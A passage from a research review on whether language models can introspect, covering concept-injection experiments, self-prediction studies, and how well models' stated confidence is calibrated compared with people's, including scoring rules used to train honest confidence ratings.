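- **Accuracy:** the description of the internal state must be true.
- **Grounding:** changing the state must change the description. A model that calls itself a transformer because developers trained it to do so is accurate but not grounded.
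- **Internality:** the state's influence must not pass through text that the model has already produced. The temperature judgments fail here.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model must represent the fact that it is in the state, and not just turn the state directly into words. Suppose researchers stimulate activations that push a model towards the word "love", and it completes "I am thinking about" with "love". It could do this without registering anything about its own thoughts.

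To test these criteria, Lindsey injected concepts into several Claude models by steering them with vectors for words such as "dust". Lindsey told the models in the prompt that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether they detected one. Injecting a "dust" vector makes the word "dust" more likely but doesn't obviously make "yes" more likely, so a correct "yes" is some evidence that the model registered the change.

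Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. A trial counted as a success only if the model claimed detection before mentioning the concept. In 100 trials without an injection, the model never claimed to detect one. Injecting the vectors also didn't make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions. In one failed trial, with the vector for "ocean", the model said the ocean remained "calm and undisturbed" while denying that it had detected anything.

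Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models. With injection at the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported detecting a thought in 53.9% of coherent responses and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%. Neither gave a false alarm in trials without an injection (30 and 50 trials, respectively). But they named the right concept in at most 14% of responses at any layer, and 75% of Qwen's wrong answers were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. They compare this to people who notice a real change in themselves and then invent an explanation. However, injection at some layers also made Qwen report that another model had received an injected thought, so part of the effect at those layers was a tendency to answer "yes".

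Singh and colleagues doubt that the models specifically detect interventions on their activations. They added trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often classified these as injected thoughts. Even when the models could choose "manipulation of the text" as an answer, they did not reliably distinguish the two kinds of trial. The earlier successes could therefore reflect a general sensitivity to anything irregular.

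### The components behind a detection report

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) looked inside three smaller models for the components that produce such reports. The researchers showed each model ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them, or at none. The model had to output the label of the affected word or "none". They scored only its first token, so it had no earlier output to draw on.

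| Model | Right position after an injection | False alarms without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 37% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 12% |

Random guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. Zou and colleagues tested each model on the 300 concepts it had located best in earlier trials, so the success rates apply only to those concepts.

The researchers found that two groups of attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention, were mainly responsible for the models' reports. A set of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported any position. One or two "router heads" in a later layer influenced which position it reported. The researchers copied gate-head outputs from a run with an injection at one word and router-head outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models then named the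 word from the router-head run in 38% to 40% of trials and the word from the gate-head run in 3% to 5%. Restoring the gate heads to their normal outputs made the answer "none" much more common, even when the router heads still carried the position.

Random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors didn't raise the rate of reports above the false-alarm rate. This is evidence against a detector that responds to any large disturbance, but the model could still have one that responds to meaningful content that doesn't fit the text. Such a detector might also respond to Singh and colleagues' prompts about obsessions. The gate heads show that the model doesn't convert a position directly into a label, but the same would be true of a simple filter. Singh and colleagues give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number passes a threshold. Such a rule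 could be very reliable without representing anything about itself.

### The criteria applied to stated confidence

A stated confidence of "95%" is accurate in Lindsey's sense if it matches the model's internal state, even if that confidence is badly misplaced. Accuracy is the hardest criterion to assess because researchers have no agreed measure of a model's confidence to compare with the stated figure. They can check reports of injected concepts because they know which concepts they injected.

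There is much better evidence that a model's confidence ratings depend on its internal state, whatever that state represents. Steering and swapping Gemma's activations changed its ratings while the question and answer stayed the same.

Whether a rating passes the internality test depends on which state it describes. Gemma rated answers from an earlier run whose activations were gone, so the rating couldn't have been based directly on them. It could still describe an evaluation that Gemma formed while reading the answer. That evaluation affected the rating through activations, so a report of it passes the test. But if "95%" means "I was sure when I chose this answer", these experiments don't show that the report passes. In an ordinary conversation, the answer's activations are usually still available, but so is its text, and the rating could be based on either.

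The fourth criterion seems too strict for a comparison with people. It requires a model to represent its own confidence, not just have it. Kumaran and colleagues' evidence for a separate evaluation shows at most that Gemma represents how good its answer is. But a person may say "I'm sure" because they are sure, without first thinking about their own mind. If that counts as a report of confidence, the same standard should apply to a model's statement.

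### Whether a model's judgment fits its own performance

Testing whether the state is specific to the model requires comparing models, because grounding cannot show this. The largest such comparison is Moran and Whiting's *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026). They use "individuated metacognition" to mean a model's ability to judge, question by question, what it in particular can do, without doing it. They asked 20 models from seven developers for yes-or-no predictions on six benchmarks covering factual recall, general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming.

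On factual tasks, the models seemed to share a single scale of difficulty. If 100 questions are ordered from easiest to hardest, a more confident model might predict success on the first 80 and a less confident one on the first 40. They would disagree about 40 questions, but only because their cutoffs differ. On the factual benchmark SQuAD, with the source passages removed, one shared scale accounted for about 55% of the variation in the models' underlying confidence.

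To find out whether the remaining differences carried any information, Moran and Whiting measured pairwise calibration. It asks whether the more confident of two models is also the one that succeeds. In this invented example, $c$ is model A's prediction minus model B's, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, and $p$ is the same difference for their results:

| Question | A predicts | B predicts | A's answer | B's answer | $c$ | $p$ |
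|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | right | wrong | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | no | yes | wrong | right | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | yes | no | wrong | right | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | yes | yes | right | right | 0 | 0 |

The measure, Kendall's $\tau_b$, takes the questions two at a time. Two questions are concordant if the one with the higher $c$ also has the higher $p$, and discordant if it has the lower $p$. With $N_c$ concordant and $N_d$ discordant pairs among $N$ pairs in total, of which $T_c$ are tied on $c$ and $T_p$ on $p$,

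$$\tau_b=\frac{N_c-N_d}{\sqrt{(N-T_c)(N-T_p)}}=\frac{3-1}{\sqrt{(6-1)(6-1)}}=0.4$$

If A had been right and B wrong on question 3, $\tau_b$ would be 1. A value of 0 means that differences in confidence don't help predict which model will succeed.

The average across pairs of real models was 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. Even these small values depended on differences in overall ability. A strong model that usually predicts success and a weak one that usually predicts failure will get a positive score even if their predictions don't track which particular questions they get right. Among models of similar accuracy, the effect disappeared on every benchmark except one, a set of mathematics problems where the average was 0.072. There it came from pairs in which only one model had training in step-by-step reasoning, and the reasoning models often solved a problem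 before answering whether they could.

Moran and Whiting also compared a model's own predictions, averaged over 20 runs, with the average prediction of all the models. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.62 and the group's had 0.75. For GPT-4o, the figures were 0.73 and 0.75. The group's advantage is weaker evidence than the pairwise result, because averaging over many models cancels out their individual quirks, so the group could do better even if each model had some information about itself.

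### Limits of yes-or-no predictions

Moran and Whiting used yes-or-no questions because models use percentage scales differently. That is a good reason, but their method could miss a model's private knowledge about itself if it appears only in finer ratings. Two models that would have stated 95% and 60% may both answer "yes" and look tied. Most of the predictions also came before any answer, so they correspond to a feeling of knowing and not to final confidence. The researchers didn't ask for a rating of a finished answer in a second version either, where they told the model that it had answered correctly with the help of a passage and asked whether it could have done so without it.

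*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports an experiment that did include finished answers. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether answers were correct, and each model was about as good at judging the other's answers as its own. This suggests that asking models before they have answered isn't the only reason the evidence for private knowledge is limited.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, identify a problem with comparing how well probes predict a model's success from its own activations and from another model's. The models they studied were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a signal of one model's success also predicts the other's. Across all questions, both kinds of probe did about equally well. On factual questions that only one of the models got right, probes on a model's own activations did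 better by roughly 5%. They had no advantage on mathematics.

The 5% may be an overestimate, because choosing these questions puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. On these questions, any information in the other model's activations about its own success points to the wrong answer. But that can happen only if activations contain some information specific to a model, so the result still supports the existence of private information. This information probably comes from what each model has memorized, and Moran and Whiting's results suggest that very little of it reaches a model's yes-or-no predictions.

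### Models that predict their own behaviour

Training can help a model report facts about itself that another model can't easily predict. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about their responses to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model that would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should answer "u" when asked for the second letter of the word it would use. Before training, models did about as well as if they had always given the most common answer.

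The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on the same kind of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new tasks, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time and GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. When the roles were reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. After further training changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%, although it had seen no examples of predictions about the new behaviour.

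Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves by working out internally what they would output and then extracting the second letter. This would explain why the models failed with long outputs such as film reviews, which a model can't work out before its first token. The models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would give in to a user's challenge. GPT-4o predicted this about Llama slightly better than Llama did, 76.5% against 74.5%.

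This is consistent with Moran and Whiting's results, because a model can work out the second letter of its own output from the output alone, while whether an answer is correct also depends on the world. Simulation could still help with confidence reports. A model that represented several possible answers internally could report low confidence when none stood out, which would fit a first-order account. Such reports would be specific to the model even if they were often wrong about whether its answers were correct.

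Without special training, models' descriptions of themselves appear to be mostly generic. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with what they did in nine evaluations, including whether they gave in to pressure. The correlation was 0.04, or 0.24 when the models could see the exact test items. It was 0.28 when the researchers asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead.

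Other studies have found that models have an advantage in reporting on themselves. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanation of its answer helped predict its behaviour better than an explanation by a different model that had given the same answer. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to how they would respond, though their performance varies between tasks. Most likely, models can use some information about themselves, but when asked plainly what they are like, they mostly give a general description of AI assistants.

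### Whether asking changes the state

Researchers also ask models to rate states other than confidence. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied ratings of happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. During 800 conversations, they asked each model to rate itself from 0 to 9 after every turn, then removed the question and rating before continuing the conversation. They also trained a probe for each state and took two readings from it, one over the response before the question and one just before the model gave its rating.

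The ratings had little to do with the model's state before the question. Even in the cases with a significant positive relationship, the probe's reading before the question explained only 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 13.6% for its reading after the question. The question moved the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with its reading after the user's real next message. Martorell and Bianchi warn that asking a model about a state can change it, so that the rating no longer describes what the researcher wanted to measure.

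Part of that shift may have little to do with the state. A question about the length of the previous response shifted the readings just as much, and a probe trained on ordinary responses might give unusual readings whenever a model is about to output a single digit. Steering along a state's direction usually changed the rating of that state as expected, but the rating was most strongly related to the probe for its own state in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. For instance, a happiness rating sometimes followed the probe for interest more closely than the probe for happiness. A similar test for stated confidence would check whether a vector that raises stated confidence also raises a model's ratings of its interest, or of how confident the user seems.

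Asking can also change a person's state, because putting an emotion into words can alter it. A question has a more limited effect on a standard language model, because it cannot change activations at earlier tokens, only how the model uses them. Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that ratings of happiness and the other states drew on activations from before the question. In the swap experiment, Gemma's confidence ratings did draw on such activations.

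## How accurate stated confidence is in models and in people

Anyone can check a model's stated confidence against the accuracy of its answers without knowing what produced that confidence. Researchers began doing this in 2022, when Kadavath and colleagues studied how well models' probabilities matched their accuracy, and Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its arithmetic. In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues got fairly well-calibrated percentages from chatbots just by asking for them. In broader tests in 2024, Miao Xiong and colleagues found that chatbots were mostly overconfident and that their confidence was least accurate on questions that require expertise.

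### Hard and easy questions

Whether a model looks overconfident depends heavily on how hard the questions are. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. Overall, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where their accuracy averaged 58.6%. On science trivia and reading comprehension, all but the small Llama 3.1 8B were underconfident.

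People are also overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is that confidence follows accuracy only loosely. Suppose someone's confidence matches their accuracy at 80% but changes by only half a point for each point of accuracy. On questions they get right 40% of the time, they state 60% and look overconfident. On questions they always get right, they state 90% and look underconfident.

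Michael and colleagues also built a test, LifeEval, that varies the difficulty without changing the subject. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the true probability. The models' stated probability averaged 34.2% for the one-year margin, where the true figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year margin, where the true figure was 92.0%.

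| Model | Average stated confidence | ECE | Rise in overconfidence with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| GPT-o3 | 54.1% | 0.029 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.2% | 0.031 | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 53.1% | 0.040 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8% | 0.063 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 0.085 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.6% | 0.098 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.7% | 0.124 | 0.78 |
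| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9% | 0.142 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.0% | 0.185 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 0.267 | 1.00 |

In the last column, 0 means that overconfidence was the same at every level of difficulty, and 1 means roughly that the model stated the same confidence however hard the question was. Claude Haiku 3 hardly adjusted its confidence to the difficulty of the question. The first five models, which the researchers classed as reasoning models, adjusted much better. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the other six.

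LifeEval is a strange test of self-knowledge, though. The chance that a guess falls within five years of someone's death depends on death rates in the population, so a model that had learned the life tables could work it out for anybody's guess. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ECE of 0.025 therefore shows that it estimates probabilities well, but not that it can tell which of its own beliefs are unreliable.

### Medicine and science

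On professional exams, language models' stated confidence has often been nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* evaluates older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, on 2,487 US medical questions. Their typical ratings ranged from 90 to 100 out of 100, and stayed above 80 whether the answer was right or wrong. Token probabilities were also high but distinguished right answers from wrong ones better.

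*Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* reports similar results for 237 nursing questions. GPT-4o rated its confidence at 8 or higher for 165 of its 166 right answers and 67 of its 71 wrong ones. Its highly rated answers were right 71% of the time, compared with 70% for all its answers, so a high rating gave almost no information about whether an answer was right. Gemini 2.0 Pro and DeepSeek V3 also gave ratings of 8 or higher to about 94% of their wrong answers.

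In the largest of these tests, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, February 2026) collected 685,000 long scientific answers from 12 open models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. The questions ranged from school arithmetic to graduate-level physics, chemistry and biology. After each answer, they asked the model for the probability that the answer was correct. They found no correlation between this probability and accuracy in the instruction-tuned models. Reasoning models did slightly better, most clearly OpenAI's gpt-oss models on the hardest questions. Agreement between repeated responses to the same question was a well-calibrated measure of confidence across models and subjects.

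"No correlation" may slightly overstate the failure. Müller and colleagues sorted the responses into bins by stated confidence and gave every non-empty bin equal weight in the correlation. Most ratings were high, so a low-confidence bin with very few responses counted as much as a full one, which makes the correlation noisy. The bunching of ratings at the top is still a serious defect, and the medical and nursing studies found it too.

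Michael and colleagues found a strong positive relationship between stated confidence and accuracy. Their results may differ from those of Müller and colleagues partly because the models they tested included several closed reasoning models. Their method also differed, since Müller and colleagues asked for a single number for confidence in one conclusion. Michael and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and had each model reason step by step, then give a probability for every option, which makes it consider how likely the other answers are.

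*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence? (2025)* describes a method that asks a model how confident it is that it can answer a question, then asks for the answer in a separate prompt. This reduced overconfidence on two sets of exam questions and made stated confidence vary with difficulty more like people's does. But because the model gives the rating before it answers, the rating is closer to a feeling of knowing than to a feeling that an answer is right.

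### Separating self-knowledge from skill

The M-ratio separates self-assessment from skill at the task, which AUROC does not. It comes from signal detection theory, which treats a decision between two options as a judgment about noisy evidence. Suppose that a model has to decide whether film reviews are positive or negative. Its skill is

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

where the hit rate is the share of positive reviews it calls positive, the false alarm rate is the share of negative reviews it calls positive, and $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. A model with rates of 69% and 31% has a $d'$ of 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. A better model with rates of 84% and 16% has a $d'$ of 2.

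If both models use all the evidence behind their answers when they rate their confidence in them, the theory predicts an AUROC of about 0.66 for the weaker model and 0.80 for the stronger one. That gap would come entirely from the difference in skill.

Meta-$d'$ is the $d'$ that an ideal rater would need in order to produce the ratings that researchers actually observe. Dividing it by the real $d'$ gives the M-ratio:

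$$M_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

If the stronger model's ratings had an AUROC of 0.66, its meta-$d'$ would be 1 and its M-ratio 0.5. The weaker model would have the same AUROC but an M-ratio of 1. The M-ratio can also exceed 1 if the rater gains information after answering, as the second-order account of confidence allows.

Servajean and Servajean measured M-ratios for three 2025 models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508, using at least 10,000 sentences per task. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether it was missing a "the". They also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so on these simple tasks the ratings reflected much of the available information.

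The correction mattered because AUROC rose and fell with skill from task to task, with a rank correlation of 0.9, while the M-ratios of GPT-5 and DeepSeek didn't change significantly. Mistral had a higher M-ratio on speech and writing than DeepSeek had on positive and negative sentences, but a lower AUROC. Bunched ratings can still carry some information, as Mistral's did on tasks where it used essentially two of the five steps. The method assumes two possible answers and bell-shaped evidence, so it is less suited to open questions such as "Who directed Fight Club?"

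In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) applied a related measure, $d'_{\text{type2}}$, to trivia. They asked each model a question in one conversation and asked whether it knew the answer in another. The measure compares how often the model answered "yes" for questions it got right and questions it got wrong. It corrects for a model's general tendency to answer "yes" but not for its skill at trivia. The two "yes" rates below are calculated from their published figures.

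| Model | Accuracy | "Yes" when right | "Yes" when wrong | $d'_{\text{type2}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.2% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were about equally good at separating what they knew from what they didn't, but Claude answered "yes" less readily. Gemini's "yes" or "no" matched its actual result on 90.7% of questions, the highest rate of the three, but always answering "yes" would have matched on 92.7%.

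All three models date from late 2025, and their developers have since released more capable ones. A more capable model may look less overconfident on the same questions only because they are easier for it, which is the hard-easy effect. Researchers would need harder questions to find out whether its self-assessment has improved.

### People and models on the same tasks

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias (2025)* compares several models with people. The people estimated that they had answered 70% of the questions correctly, which was about 4 points too high, and models with similar accuracy overestimated themselves by much more. When people were completely sure of an answer, they were as overconfident as the models. As confidence fell, people became less overconfident and the models became more so.

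In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) asked both people and chatbots to predict American football games and Oscar winners, and to guess what 20 quick sketches depicted. Both groups rated their confidence in each answer and then estimated how many they had got right. The AUROCs in the table are averages over individual people or over repeated runs of a model, so differences in how people use the rating scale don't affect them.

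| Task | Participant | Estimated score | Actual score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football games | People | 58.7% | 60.6% | 0.62 |
| | ChatGPT-3.5 | 67.1% | 66.4% | 0.61 |
| | Bard | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0.62 |
| Nine Oscars | People | 4.3 | 3.7 | 0.68 |
| | ChatGPT-3.5 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 0.79 |
| | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 6.1 | 6.1 | 0.63 |
| 20 sketches | People | 12.9 | 12.4 | 0.83 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 16.1 | 12.5 | 0.77 |
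| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.4 | 0.9 | 0.83 |

Neither models nor people were consistently better at estimating their own scores. On football, ChatGPT-3.5's estimates of its score had a smaller average error than people's estimates of theirs, but they barely changed from week to week. They had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, while its actual score varied by 12.5 points, so the estimates were right on average but were little help in predicting a bad week.

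People and models differed most clearly on the sketches. Both estimated their scores before and after the 20 sketches, without learning which guesses were right. On average, people's first estimates were off by 2.95 sketches and their second by 2.36. ChatGPT-4's average error rose from 1.47 to 3.67. Gemini 1.5 Flash recognized about one sketch out of 20, yet its estimate of its score rose from 10.0 to 14.4.

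People learned a little from doing the task. *Carnegie Mellon University's AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* quotes Cash's illustration of people who expect 18 right answers, get 15 and then estimate 16. In the sketch experiment, the average estimate fell only from 13.1 to 12.9.

Cash and colleagues explain the difference by the cues available. In Koriat's classification, people can judge their performance from the task, the circumstances, or their own experience of doing it, such as how easily an answer came. Cash and Oppenheimer have argued elsewhere that chatbots almost certainly lack experience-based cues, because these depend on feelings. But a cue can inform a confidence judgment without being felt. Gemma's confidence ratings draw on activations that form while it processes an answer, and these could serve as such cues. ChatGPT-4's ratings of individual sketches also distinguished its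 right guesses from its wrong ones fairly well. It seems to have had useful information about single guesses but failed to turn it into a sensible estimate of its total.

The comparison is also uneven because the human results came from 164 people, while the ChatGPT results came from 30 runs of one model. The chatbots are from 2023 and 2024, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

### What listeners make of a model's confidence

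A well-calibrated number can still mislead a listener who doesn't take it at face value. People generally overestimate how accurate language models are, according to UC Irvine's (2025) account of research by Steyvers and colleagues. Participants were more confident in the models' answers than the models' own token probabilities justified. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming found that people also attribute more confidence to an AI system than to another person who gives the same response. A model might therefore seem surer than a person with the same accuracy, even if both sounded equally sure.

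Listeners also differ from one another. Steyvers and colleagues varied the certainty of the wording and the length of the explanation, then compared participants' average ratings across the nine combinations. The correlation between two participants averaged 0.55 in two of the experiments and 0.34 in the third. People agree to some extent about which explanations sound surer, but a developer can't choose wording that conveys the same probability to everyone.

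### How training changes the report

Instruction tuning usually raises a model's stated confidence. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters before and after instruction tuning. Stated confidence rose in all nine combinations of model and question set. On easy science questions, Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence rose from 49.2% to 90.4%, while its accuracy stayed at 82.2%.

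Higher confidence often improved calibration. Llama had been badly underconfident on those questions, and its ECE fell from 0.330 to 0.085. The ECE of stated confidence fell in six of the nine combinations, although the ECE of token probabilities rose in all nine. But Zhang and colleagues found that stated ratings became less well calibrated after instruction tuning. Both results make sense if tuning raises ratings more or less regardless of accuracy, because higher ratings improve calibration in an underconfident model and worsen it in others.

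To make the ratings honest, developers can reward them with a proper scoring rule, one under which stating the true probability gives the best expected score. The usual choice is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Suppose that a model has a 70% chance of being right. If it states 70%, its expected score is

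$$0.7\,(1-0.7)^2 + 0.3\,(0-0.7)^2 = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21$$

If it states 95%, the expected score is

$$0.7\,(1-0.95)^2 + 0.3\,(0-0.95)^2 \approx 0.002 + 0.271 \approx 0.273$$

Stating 50% gives 0.25 and stating 100% gives 0.30. For any true probability $q$, the expected score works out as

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The first term doesn't depend on what the model states, and the second is zero only when $p = q$, so stating a confidence above or below the true probability raises the average penalty. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead of the squared difference, a model with a 70% chance of being right would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%, so it would learn to exaggerate.

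The reward Guo and colleagues used is a form of the Brier score, because $2p-p^2$ equals $1-(1-p)^2$. Their training reduced ECE and cut the share of wrong answers given with more than 70% confidence from 88.6% to 3.9%. The model could have achieved a low ECE by stating its overall accuracy, 36%, every time, but its Brier score would then have been about 0.23. The trained model's score was lower, at 0.166, so it had also learned to distinguish some of its right answers from its wrong ones.

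A proper reward doesn't always work by itself. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, point out that this kind of training can reward only the ratings a model actually produces. Before training, the three reasoning models they examined gave fewer than 5% of their answers a rating below 50%. If $\pi_i$ is the probability of a rating, $u_i$ its expected reward and $J$ the average reward over all ratings, the push towards that rating is

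$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where $\eta_i$ is the model's raw score for it. In the example above, suppose that the model states 95% in 99 cases out of 100 and 70% in the remaining one. The push towards the honest rating is then about 25 times weaker than if the two ratings were equally common.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a supervised step before training with rewards. They had the model attempt each question 50 times to measure its success rate. For each answer, they then trained it to state a number halfway between that rate and 1 if the answer was right, or halfway between that rate and 0 if it was wrong. They balanced the examples so that low ratings were as common as high ones. All the training questions for Qwen3-8B were mathematical.

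| Training of Qwen3-8B | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.72 | 0.469 | 0.66 |
| Supervised step | 0.142 | 0.80 | 0.255 | 0.61 |
| Brier reward | 0.145 | 0.82 | 0.312 | 0.69 |
| Both | 0.086 | 0.86 | 0.182 | 0.71 |

The supervised step on its own nearly halved calibration error (ECE) in other subjects but made AUROC worse. The model stated lower confidence on unfamiliar questions, but its confidence was no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

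Park and colleagues trained models to say "yes" or "no" to whether they knew an answer, rather than give a percentage. They made many slightly altered copies of each model and moved its weights towards the copies that scored best. A copy earned one point for a right answer and another if its separate "yes" or "no" was correct. Without the first point, a model could have scored perfectly by answering everything wrong and denying that it knew anything. For Qwen2.5 3B, $d'_{\text{type2}}$ rose from 0.29 to 1.02, slightly above the closed models' figures. The improvement carried over to other languages and to invented facts that a model had been taught beforehand, so the models probably hadn't just memorized which trivia questions were hard.

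### Why accuracy doesn't settle whether the states are the same

A model can state accurate confidence without being in a state like a person's feeling that an answer is right. For example, training on success rates could teach it to state 95% confidence for any question about a capital and 50% for any question about a medieval battle. These ratings could be calibrated and even have a respectable AUROC on a mixed quiz, but the model would give the same rating whether it had answered "Canberra" or "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital. Wang and colleagues' targets partly avoided this problem because they also depended on whether the particular answer was right.

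Where the same things are difficult for people and models, a model could rate its own accuracy nearly as well by imitating people's confidence as by monitoring itself. In the sketch experiment, people's accuracy on each word had a correlation of 0.87 with ChatGPT-4's, so a model that only predicted how sure a person would be about a sketch could have rated its own guesses quite well. Servajean and Servajean therefore make no claim about whether the models they tested monitor themselves or mimic people who do.

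People who are completely sure of their answers are often wrong, but that doesn't mean they weren't sure. An overconfident model could likewise be confident internally and still be wrong. Alternatively, its internal state could be more accurate than the confidence it states, as Guo and colleagues' training results suggest.

People and models make similar mistakes, but this is weak evidence that their confidence reports reflect the same internal state. Any rater whose confidence loosely follows accuracy will show the hard-easy effect (overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones), whatever internal process produces the confidence. Models also tend to round to multiples of 5%, as people do, but they could easily have learned this from human writing.

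Accuracy provides some evidence about the first part of the confidence role, which requires that support for an answer raise confidence in it. If a model's ratings separate its right answers from its wrong ones on new material, after a correction for skill, they probably respond to something relevant. If the ratings don't separate them, the result is harder to interpret, because the ratings may be responding to poor clues. When Cash and colleagues pooled people's ratings of their football predictions, the AUROC was 0.52, barely above chance. Those people presumably still had reasons for feeling surer about some games than others, but those reasons were not much use for predicting the results.
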